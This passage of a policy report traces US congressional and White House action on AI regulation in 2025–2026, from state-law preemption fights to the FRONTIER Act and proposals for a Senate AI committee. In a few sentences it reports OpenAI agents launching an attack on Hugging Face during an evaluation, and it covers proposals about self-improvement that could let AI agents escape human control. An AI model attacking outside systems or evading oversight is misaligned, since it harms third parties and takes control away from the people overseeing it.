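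EPIC told the FTC on July 31 that the agency has no power to preempt state law. That may be too broad, because a binding federal regulation can override state law, as in the airbag case described earlier. But a policy statement is not a binding regulation. In a 2009 case about drug labels, the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's bare assertion that its rules overrode state lawsuits, and a judge would probably treat the FTC's statement the same way. In late November the statement was still a proposal, and Colorado's original act, its obvious target, no longer existed.

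### One standard or fifty

Supporters of preemption also make a policy argument that is independent of these legal theories. In his order, Trump argues that 50 sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for startups, and that the United States is in a race it could lose. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Cruz at a May 2025 hearing that it was hard to imagine how his company would comply with 50 different regimes. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a group backed by Meta, said after the Senate vote that China would benefit from the patchwork of state laws.

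Most state AI laws put few duties on private companies, and the three laws on frontier developers are near-copies of one another that mostly don't cover startups, so the claim that companies face fifty different regimes is an exaggeration so far. The complaint that differing state laws burden startups is more convincing for laws on how businesses use AI in hiring, lending or health care, where a small software company may have customers in 20 states with different definitions and paperwork.

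The phrase "minimally burdensome national standard" combines two goals, light rules and uniform rules, and much of the disagreement comes from people who want only one of them. The argument about competition with China supports light rules more than uniform ones. A strict national standard would also be uniform, but few supporters of the 2025 clause were asking for one. OpenAI has backed matching state laws as a second-best route to uniformity. Critics of the FTC's statement or the executive order may not object to a national standard if Congress writes it and it protects people at least as well as the state laws do.

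Supporters of state laws usually begin by pointing to Congress's failure to legislate. "This body has proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology," Blackburn told her colleagues before the 99–1 vote, and she listed bills on privacy and AI imitations that Congress had failed to pass. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told The Texas Tribune that if Washington does nothing and states are barred from acting, the government has in effect chosen innovation over everything else. The House clause would also have lasted ten years, a very long time in AI. Had it become law in July 2025, California could not have enforced SB 53 until 2035.

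Hung draws on telecommunications, self-driving cars and data privacy to argue for a compromise in which federal and state governments share regulation and learn from local experiments. The proposal is attractive but does not settle the hardest question, which is whose law prevails when the two disagree. State laws also affect bargaining in Washington. A company that already has to obey California's laws has some reason to accept federal duties in exchange for relief from state ones. It loses that reason if Congress suspends state laws first. For people who want an eventual national standard, this is probably the best argument against a moratorium on state AI laws. In November, the sponsors of the leading House bill were moving toward floor preemption.

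### What could have changed the outcome

Political scientists call this kind of study process tracing. They reconstruct the steps in one case and check whether each explanation fits all of them, which is a good way to rule some out. The filibuster did not directly stop the clause in July 2025, because the budget bill needed only a simple majority. Lack of support from big companies or the White House can't explain the defeat either, since both backed the clause. Democrats lacked the votes to remove it by themselves, so it could not have failed that night without a split among Republicans.

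The filibuster affected the outcome indirectly. Cruz used the budget bill because an ordinary bill needed 60 votes. To satisfy the Byrd rule, he then tied the clause to broadband money, which drew new opponents. If the Senate had decided every bill by simple majority, Cruz could have proposed a plain moratorium on state AI laws without putting anyone's internet grant at risk. It might have passed with 50 Republican votes and Vance's tie-breaking vote, though Blackburn would still have objected.

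It is much harder to say which pressure moved the Republicans who mattered, because governors, attorneys general, parents' groups, musicians and states worried about broadband all pushed in the same direction during the same few weeks. Blackburn's floor speech mentioned governors, state legislators, attorneys general and House members, but politicians don't always give their real reasons. Preemption also failed in the defense bill, where the Byrd rule did not apply, which suggests that the broadband problem was not essential to the outcome. The comparison is only partial, though, because the defense bill also differed in needing Democratic votes.

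The influence of public opinion is even harder to trace in these events. Polls showed more voters against blocking state laws than for it, and senators may have had that in mind when Cruz offered to spare them a recorded vote. But the visible pressure came from officeholders and organized groups. A governor who calls a senator from the same party has more influence than a survey respondent who has barely heard of the bill, and the governor may want to keep power in the state capital.

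The executive order applied to every state, so researchers can't compare states with and without it to see whether it caused the drop in the number of states passing AI laws in the first half of 2026. The White House's influence is easier to see in Utah, where it objected to one particular bill in a memo.

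## Federal AI bills that passed and bills that stalled

Since 2023, Congress has passed one prominent AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and AI provisions in annual defense bills. Nearly all other AI bills have stalled, including bipartisan ones that few people opposed.

### How many bills there are and who sponsors them

By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) from the law firm Steptoe gives a rough idea of who sponsors these bills and how far they get, though it covers only a selection and names only the lead sponsors in each chamber. Its sections on consumer protection and on restrictions for companies cover 42 bills, which the table sorts by the sponsors' party.

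| Lead sponsors | Bills | Passed at least one chamber | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans only | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Democrats only | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Both parties | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Ten of the bills, about a quarter, had lead sponsors from both parties, and none of the ten had passed either chamber by June 2026. These figures don't show that working with the other party hurts a bill, because the tracker's sponsor listings can leave out bipartisan work. For instance, the tracker lists the TAKE IT DOWN Act under two Republicans, although Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced it with Ted Cruz.

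The tracker also misses proposals that became law as part of larger bills. It lists the FIGHT China Act, which would restrict American investment in Chinese AI and other technology, as only introduced, although Congress had already enacted a version of it in the defense bill of December 2025.

Committees approve more AI bills than the chambers vote on. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The theory of agenda control would predict this if the bills divided Republicans. The House may instead have lacked time for some of them, since it had few working days left before the election.

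### The TAKE IT DOWN Act and a bill that resembles it

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fake ones made with AI, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint. The Senate passed it in February 2025 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The House passed it 409 to 2 on April 28, and Trump signed it on May 19.

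The bill had unusually good advocates, including teenage girls who told Congress that classmates had made fake nude pictures of them, and Melania Trump, who campaigned for it. Large technology companies also supported the bill, which put no duties on companies that build AI models. Some civil liberties groups warned that platforms would delete lawful images because the 48-hour deadline left little time to check complaints, but they persuaded almost no one in Congress.

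Even this bill needed two attempts. The Senate first passed it in December 2024, and party leaders then added it to a year-end spending package. That package collapsed, and the bill expired when that Congress ended.

The DEFIANCE Act would let the victims covered by the TAKE IT DOWN Act sue people who make or share sexual deepfakes. The Senate passed it on January 13, 2026, but the House had not by June, according to Steptoe. Since both bills address the same victims, sympathy for them can't explain why only the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law. Republicans may be less comfortable with a new kind of lawsuit than with a new crime, and the president's wife had campaigned for the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

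### Defense bills and chip exports

Congress has put AI provisions into every recent defense bill. The bill passed in December 2024 included a policy statement that AI should not weaken human control over nuclear weapons. The bill passed a year later required the Defense Department to set up a committee on AI systems that might match human intelligence, and it included the limits on investment in China. Most of these provisions apply to the government's own conduct, so AI companies have little reason to fight them.

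Limits on selling advanced chips to China are different because they reduce American companies' sales. The GAIN AI Act would make exporters certify that American buyers have first claim on the chips. The Senate included it in its version of the 2025 defense bill, but negotiators dropped it after Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and the White House opposed it. Within days of the final text's release, Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips to China.

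Members have since proposed other controls. The bipartisan MATCH Act would restrict exports of chipmaking machines. The RESTRICT Act, from a New York Democrat, would bar most sales of the most advanced AI chips to countries such as China. The Washington Sun reported that, as of December 3, Congress was still considering stricter chip controls for this year's defense bill and lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval before acting. Negotiators seem reluctant to include a provision the president dislikes, even in a must-pass bill.

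### The Schumer forums

In 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer worked with another Democrat and two Republicans to try to get the Senate to pass comprehensive AI legislation. Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer* describes three summer briefings to teach senators the basics of AI, as well as preparations for nine "insight forums" that fall. The guest list for the first forum included Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates.

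In May 2024, the four senators who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group released a report, or "roadmap". It recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and put safeguards around it (Jalonick, 2024). The group had set out to complement the work of the standing committees, and the roadmap left most bills for them to write. This avoided a fight over jurisdiction, but it also meant that a year's effort produced no comprehensive bill for the Senate to vote on.

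Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, blame the secrecy of the Senate's AI forums for the stalled legislation. They list bipartisan bills on election deepfakes, high-risk AI and personal data that failed after the forums. The press and the public could not attend, and the Senate never published a full record. Hickok and Rotenberg had asked Schumer in June 2023 to open the meetings, and they argue that public hearings would have helped people understand the proposals and the need to act.

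Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations, and some evidence supports this. When Klobuchar asked the Senate in July 2024 to pass bills on AI in elections by unanimous consent, a Republican objected. Open hearings might have produced a better roadmap, but they would not have removed that objection. Congress held many public hearings on children's online safety, which grieving parents attended, and still did not finish a bill.

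### Children and chatbots

The Kids Online Safety Act, which is mainly about social media, would have required platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors from harms such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024. House Republican leaders worried that it would lead platforms to censor lawful speech, and the House never voted on it.

The chatbot bills have a similar problem. Nearly everyone wants to protect children, but members of Congress disagree about how. The Future of Privacy Forum identified five major proposals, and Steptoe's summaries show how much they differ. The CHAT Act and the GUARD Act rely on checking users' ages. Cruz's bill would require family accounts for children and parental consent for teenagers. A bill from Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, would let people sue companies that fail to build in protections.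 The SAFE BOTs Act would require much less, mainly that a chatbot tell minors it is not a person or a licensed professional.

The SAFE BOTs Act, the mildest of the five bills, has advanced furthest. The House passed it in June as part of the KIDS Act, a larger package sponsored by Republican committee chair Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, but it had not become law by early December. In September, GUARD Act sponsors Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were still pressing leaders for a vote on their own AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

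State law is an obstacle here too. In December 2025, House Republicans released a package of children's bills that would have overridden many state laws, and parents' groups opposed it partly for that reason. Even when both parties agree on a subject, a federal bill that overlaps with state laws can lead to a dispute over preemption.

### Why some measures pass

The table compares seven measures on features that might help or hurt a bill's chances of passing. The entries are rough judgments, and seven hand-picked cases can't show how much each feature matters.

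| Measure | Narrow subject | Main appeal | In a must-pass bill | Fight over state law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Yes | Victims | No | No | Law |
| Limits on investment in China | Yes | Security | Yes | No | Law |
| GAIN AI Act | Yes | Security | Yes, in the Senate | No | Dropped |
| DEFIANCE Act | Yes | Victims | No | No | Passed only the Senate |
| Kids Online Safety Act (2024) | No | Victims | No | Some | Passed only the Senate |
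| Future of AI Innovation Act | No | Research and standards | No | No | Not passed |
| Great American AI Act draft | No | Security | No | Yes | Replaced by a narrower bill |

Both bills that passed were narrow and avoided a serious fight over state law. The GAIN AI Act and the DEFIANCE Act shared those features but didn't become law, so the features aren't enough to get a bill enacted. The White House backed the TAKE IT DOWN Act and fought the GAIN AI Act, and that difference may matter more than the content of the bills.

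Bills can also stall without strong opposition. Senators John Hickenlooper, Maria Cantwell and two Republicans reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026. It would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing center, a firm legal basis, according to the Office of Sen. John Hickenlooper's *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation, Strengthen U.S. Leadership* (2026). Nobody was campaigning hard against the bill, but few voters had heard of it, so leaders lost nothing by giving the floor time to other bills.

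### The Great American AI Act: audits in exchange for state laws

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and two more members from each party released a 269-page draft that offered real federal duties in exchange for limits on state law. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Trahan wrote that Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, had convinced her to take part.

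Under the draft bill described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents within 15 days. Each would also have to hire a federally licensed auditor to review the developer every six months. Unlike the auditors in Illinois, these auditors would also judge whether a company's plan was good enough.

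Violations could cost $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year. That is 73% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold but 0.7% for one that takes in $50 billion.

In return, the draft would impose its three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) counted the Illinois safety law among those that would survive, but Trahan's office listed it with California's and New York's safety laws as one the draft would "federalize". The draft would also block California's rule that developers publish summaries of their training data.

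The rest of the draft came from other lawmakers' bills. It included provisions from several bipartisan measures, among them the Future of AI Innovation Act (DLA Piper, 2026). Combining the bills gave more members a stake in the draft, but it also meant more groups could find a provision they disliked.

Bullock thought the draft was the best federal plan for frontier AI so far, but that Congress should not pass it as written. The argument for it was that a federal agency could oversee auditors in ways a state cannot. Illinois lets AI companies choose and pay their auditors and gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for the audits, so auditors may compete by being lenient. The draft would let a federal agency license auditors, set minimum standards and revoke the licenses of bad ones. The argument seems right, provided the Commerce Department wants to do the job. Bullock noted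 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had shown little interest in AI safety.

Critics of the draft argued that nobody knew how many state laws it would block. Bullock pointed out that no existing preemption statute uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have no precedent to follow. The Future of Privacy Forum gave the example of a state chatbot law that requires a company to change how it trains a model, which regulates both a finished product and its development.

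### Objections from both sides

Opponents on the left mostly objected to losing state laws. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, and the ACLU opposed preemption, as did Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president said the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum one. The leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union called the draft a giveaway to a few very rich companies.

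The more damaging criticism came from Trahan's own party. On the day of the draft's release, a House Democratic commission on AI announced that it couldn't support it, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Ted Lieu of California, one of the commission's leaders, said it was writing its own plan for "when Democrats are in control next year". Democrats who expected to win in November had a good reason to refuse a compromise in June, since they could hope for better terms in January.

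Republicans were also divided. Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called federal preemption a "non-starter". House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted preemption but preferred to wait for Guthrie's committee to write it. NetChoice, a technology trade group, liked much of the draft but complained that its "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets.

The draft was a compromise, and most organized groups disliked what their side had given up. A compromise can still pass if party leaders push it through, but Obernolte and Trahan did not have that backing. Bullock described them as relatively junior members.

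### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Obernolte introduced a much shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with five original cosponsors, including Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft. The sponsors kept the draft's rules on frontier models and narrowed its limits on state law.

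The FRONTIER Act would require any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a report on each new model and notify the government of serious incidents, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A company that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and has more than $50 million in revenue, would have to publish a safety plan and undergo an annual audit. If its spending is above $10 billion and its revenue is above $5 billion, a licensed outside organization would assess it continuously and could see its unredacted records at any time.

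The definition of a serious incident includes losing control of a model, even if nobody is hurt. That might have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, which fell below California's threshold. But the definition excludes some behavior inside a "designed evaluation", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation when they launched the attack. A company's lawyers would certainly argue that the exclusion applies in such a case.

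The standard for the outside assessors is loose. A company's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The June draft published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) contains the same test. A company that expects its model to cure diseases could use those benefits to justify considerable risk.

The bill would give the Commerce Department a new power to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require new findings. The company could demand a hearing and go to court. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

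The FRONTIER Act would block only new state requirements on the subjects it covers, which are transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. It would spare laws that protect minors and laws on how businesses use AI. This is close to the one-for-one exchange that Bullock had called a reasonable compromise. The block would be narrower than the one in the June draft, but it might be permanent, because the summary mentions no three-year limit. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the block would apply to existing laws, even though the summary lists the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the clause's targets.

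Some critics of the June draft viewed the new bill more favorably. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes auditing of AI companies, called it "meaningfully better" in a statement on Capitol Releases. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who had backed the June draft, said feedback from researchers and advocates had improved the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

In September the Senate seemed more likely to act first. Klobuchar, Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were working on a bill about AI and catastrophic risks, and Cruz mentioned biological and nuclear threats. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, quoted sources who thought it was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. OpenAI urged Congress to pass something before it adjourned. Unlike the House drafts, the Senate bill had a narrow subject, a security argument and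 a party leader's support, but it had not become law by early December either.

### A floor instead of a ceiling

After the election, Trahan moved to revise the FRONTIER Act toward floor preemption. The change addresses the main Democratic objection to the bill but removes much of its appeal to companies, which had hoped to follow one set of rules.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported in late November that Matt Schruers, who heads the trade association CCIA, was leading the case against letting states go further than federal law. Obernolte had wanted preemption from the start, and a revision that lets states go further may lose his support or that of other Republicans. Democrats won't need Republican votes to pass the bill in the House next year, but they will in the Senate.

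A second bipartisan group, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety plans, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The bill would set federal minimum standards, and Maloy said it would leave room for "Utah and other states" to write their own safeguards. The White House had helped stop a Utah safety bill nine months earlier, so a Utah Republican has a reason to want that room beyond general support for states' rights.

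The sponsors haven't finished the text, and an outline draws less opposition than a bill. Still, the proposal shows that at least one House Republican will support binding federal rules on frontier developers that leave states free to pass stricter ones.

### The White House's voluntary reviews

The administration has preferred to act without a vote in Congress. A few days before the June draft came out, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let federal agencies examine new frontier models before release. Bullock reports that the National Security Agency leads the tests of what the models could do in a cyberattack. The order was a real change for a White House that had mostly treated AI safety rules as an obstacle, but companies can decline the review.

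The weakness of relying on voluntary reviews and older laws became clear on June 12, when the administration used its export control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. Anthropic couldn't practically separate foreign users from American ones, so the order effectively took the model off the market. Bullock objected that the government had improvised with a law meant for other purposes and denied the company due process.

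The FRONTIER Act's emergency power seems to be a response to that episode, since it includes time limits, a hearing and judicial review. It would also be the only way federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The table compares the four approaches.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July version | SAFE AI Act outline | White House order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
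| Binding on companies | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside checks | Licensed auditors | Auditors and licensed assessors | Outside review | Federal tests before release |
| Way to stop a dangerous model | Court injunction | Emergency order | Emergency order | None |
| Effect on state law | Ceiling on AI development rules for three years | Ceiling on frontier safety rules | Floor | None |

### Plans for January 2027

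Within weeks of winning their majority, Senate Democrats were already arguing about how to move quickly on AI (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). Hickenlooper's proposal for a select committee was not new. Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked both party leaders for one in September, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could destroy humanity (Office of Sen. Ruben Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made the same request later that month (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026).

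A select committee would help only if it could do more than hold hearings. The Senate's intelligence committee can write bills and send them to the floor, but its committee on aging cannot. Giving an AI committee that power would take subjects away from Commerce, Judiciary and other committees, whose chairs waited two years in the minority to run them and have good reason to object. Hickenlooper tried to reassure them by writing that the new committee would "complement" theirs, much as the Schumer group had promised in 2023. Republicans could also filibuster the resolution that creates it.

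Chris Van Hollen's proposed joint committee would need the agreement of both the House and the Senate, and most joint committees can't send bills to the floor. Reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995, would be easier. Van Hollen wants this too. Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the law that created it, so Congress could revive it by restoring its funding in a spending bill.

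Hickenlooper and Van Hollen both want independent evaluations of AI companies, and both raised the idea of banning some forms of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Hickenlooper asked colleagues only to consider a ban. Giella reports that Van Hollen's version targets self-improvement that could let AI agents escape human control. Either ban would be hard to write into law, because developers already use AI to help build new models and legislators would have to decide how much help to allow. Van Hollen also wants tighter export controls and more oversight of how AI companies raise money.

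Van Hollen lost the leadership race, so Schumer will decide which of these ideas reach the floor. His office has promised a comprehensive bill and says he has been working on it with the incoming committee chairs for months. This approach avoids the dispute over a new committee, but it again divides work on AI among several chairs, as the 2024 roadmap did. In the House, Lieu's commission promised a plan for Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries by the end of the year.

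A comprehensive bill would let Schumer trade one group's priorities for another's, but it would also tie every other issue in the bill to the fight over preemption. He could instead bring up chip controls, chatbot rules and frontier safety separately and attach whatever Trump will accept to the next defense bill. That would be less impressive, but Congress has passed most of its AI provisions this way.

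## Populist opposition inside both parties

Any AI bill that Schumer brings to the floor in January will set populists in both parties against their colleagues. The evidence about these splits is mostly what politicians and organizers have said, signed and sponsored. Statements are weak evidence, because a senator risks almost nothing by calling AI companies reckless on television. Sponsoring a bill is slightly stronger evidence, since it takes staff time and may annoy the president, but a sponsor who expects no vote on the bill still risks little. Votes are better evidence, though party leaders choose which ones happen and have allowed few on AI.

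### The Republican case for regulation

Josh Hawley talks about AI as a dangerous product. At a hearing he chaired on September 30, 2026, he argued that if an AI agent shuts down a bank or an emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He had just announced a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and make clear that criminal hacking laws apply to both. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified, warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a requirement that is hard to apply when software does the hacking. He preferred strict liability, which makes developers pay for damage even if they were careful.

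Hawley also campaigns on jobs and children, and he has added a religious argument. In a 2025 speech to the National Conservatism Conference, he attacked transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to overcome human limits, as incompatible with American tradition.

Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist and now a podcast host, has called AI one of the "most dangerous technologies in the history of mankind", as quoted by Responsible Statecraft. His demands are milder than this language. He told Reuters that the risks justified at least a basic regulatory framework, according to PYMNTS. In May, Bannon and dozens of other Trump allies asked the White House to require a government review of the most powerful models before release, and complained about the influence of "unelected elites" (Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026)).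 Activists such as Amy Kremer, a Tea Party organizer who helped put on Trump's rally of January 6, 2021, make a similar case, and Trump's supporters can't easily dismiss any of these critics as liberals.

### Growth, China and free enterprise

The other Republican camp argues that AI will make the country richer and that regulation would hand the lead to China. The administration's action plan called for a private sector "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" (Roll Call, April 2026). Cruz wants free markets and free speech to guide the technology (Bolt, 2026, *Ted Cruz*). David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, warned in January that America could lose the AI race through too much pessimism (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). He had earlier blamed public hostility to AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate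 AI because of genuine dislike*).

This camp sometimes acknowledges AI's drawbacks. Trump conceded in May that AI would probably kill jobs, but predicted it would also create many (Washington Examiner's *Trump says AI will probably kill jobs* (2026)). On its own, the argument about China is also less decisive about how much to regulate than its supporters suggest, because politicians use it to justify export controls, which chipmakers oppose, as well as preemption and faster construction.

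The two camps met on September 9 in Dallas, where Republicans were holding their midterm convention. At a nearby policy forum, Joe Allen, formerly the "transhumanism editor" of Bannon's podcast, debated Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist and co-founder of the data company Palantir. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) reports that Allen called AI agents "algorithmic immigrants" that had already broken into other companies. Allen said technology was deranging children and billionaires had made the decisions without consulting people like him. Lonsdale replied that Americans had always grown rich through new technology, from railroads to the 747, and suggested that Chinese propaganda was driving the complaints. Allen noted that this claim rested partly on a report about 200 little-seen social media accounts.

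Smith thought Allen dominated the debate but reports no vote, and a hard-right crowd at a policy event isn't a representative sample of Republican voters. The debate is better evidence that attacks on AI companies fit easily into the language Trump's movement already uses about immigration and elites.

### Trump calls the danger a hoax

In August, Trump complained that Congress wanted to regulate the AI industry "out of business", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump Says Congress Wants to Regulate AI Industry ‘Out of Business’*. The pressure on him grew in September, when an Anthropic researcher resigned and estimated about a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also published an essay that month calling for slower development.

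Trump responded on September 14 in a series of social media posts. He called the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a "HOAX" and claimed there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Vice President Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him (Stan, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, 2026).

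His administration had been treating the danger as real. It blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and restored access several weeks later, and OpenAI limited the release of a new model at its request, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* (2026). At the White House two weeks after the posts, AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". He seems to object much more to laws that bind companies than to federal control that he directs himself.

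More than a dozen Republicans in Congress told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". Representative Ralph Norman of South Carolina, usually a Trump loyalist, said the concerns were not a hoax, and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey said lawmakers shouldn't be "cavalier". Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana worried that AI could become something like an independent species. Hawley and Representative Nick Langworthy of New York said Congress had a legitimate role in regulating AI. Johnson replied that Trump was only rejecting predictions that everyone would be dead in ten years.

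The dozen or so members are a small share of the about 270 Republicans in Congress, though reporters didn't ask all of them. Rejecting the word "hoax" also doesn't commit anyone to regulation. Thom Tillis told MS NOW, "It's a real thing," but in 2025 he was the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium on state AI laws. Kennedy went further and was due to introduce a bill that week requiring a "kill switch" for AI systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

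Some Republicans distrust AI companies so much that they disbelieve the companies' warnings. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) found Republicans who dismissed the talk of apocalypse as a money grab. Trump similarly asked why an industry's leaders would ever ask for regulation. Hostility to big technology companies can therefore lead a Republican to oppose an AI safety bill, especially one that OpenAI or Anthropic supports.

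Among Republicans, open opposition to Trump has been rarer than criticism of AI. By the afternoon after he signed his December 2025 order against state AI laws, no Republican in Congress known for caution about AI had condemned it, and the only one to comment said Trump was right, according to Beecher Local's *GOP lawmakers silent on Trump's EO punishing state AI guardrails* (2025). Less than a day is a short test, but several of these members had denounced the industry for months and could have issued a critical statement in minutes.

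### Democrats who want to stop and Democrats who want to bargain

Bernie Sanders has gone further than any other senator in seeking limits on AI. Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* describes an interview in which Sanders asked what people would do when they had no jobs. By September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat and former labor organizer, were proposing to ban artificial superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules.

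*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The word usually means something far beyond human ability. Some models already on sale arguably meet the proposal's lower standard, so a court could read the ban as covering products that people use every day. The second part of the definition, AI capable of planning and carrying out the "disempowerment of humanity", is closer to what seems to worry the sponsors. In early September the proposal had no bill number, committee or list of cosponsors, according to Forkast.

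Sanders also wants the public to share in AI's profits and the United States to work with China on AI's dangers. He met Sam Altman in June to discuss public ownership of AI (Cappelletti and Kim, *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting*, 2026). In April he held a discussion with American and Chinese scientists and dismissed criticism from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026).

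Sanders would pause the development of frontier models, but many other Democrats want rules and worry about damaging an American industry. In August five Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff, asked the administration to explain its "unpredictable oversight" of these models, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). Gillibrand warned that if Washington could pull American models with little notice, foreign customers "will plan around that uncertainty" (Fortune, 2026). Ted Lieu, a member of the House Democratic leadership, talks about balancing guardrails against innovation and the race with China (Representative Lieu's office, *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI*, 2026).

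Lawmakers who show this caution can still support regulation. Warner tried to pass an AI safety bill in the Senate around the end of September, but a Republican objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Lieu has a bipartisan bill with Nathaniel Moran of Texas that would require a kill switch a person can operate. Organized labor is also divided. Unions whose members fear losing work to AI want limits on it, while construction unions want the jobs building data centers.

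The left complains that Democratic leaders took up AI too late. After the September warnings, Casar called the situation an emergency and demanded hearings, according to Common Dreams. The complaint is a little unfair for 2025 and 2026, when Democrats were in the minority and couldn't schedule hearings or votes. It is fairer for 2023 and 2024, when Schumer controlled the Senate and his forums produced a roadmap instead of a bill. Lieu told The Hill in July that he couldn't name one law with AI guardrails passed under House Republican leaders. He overlooked the TAKE IT DOWN Act, one of the few such laws.

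### Sanders and Bannon at the same conference

On September 15, the day after Trump's posts, Sanders and Bannon both appeared at the "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI. *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite* (Hale, 2026) presents this as a joint call for oversight. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) reports only that they were at the same conference, so they may not have shared a stage.

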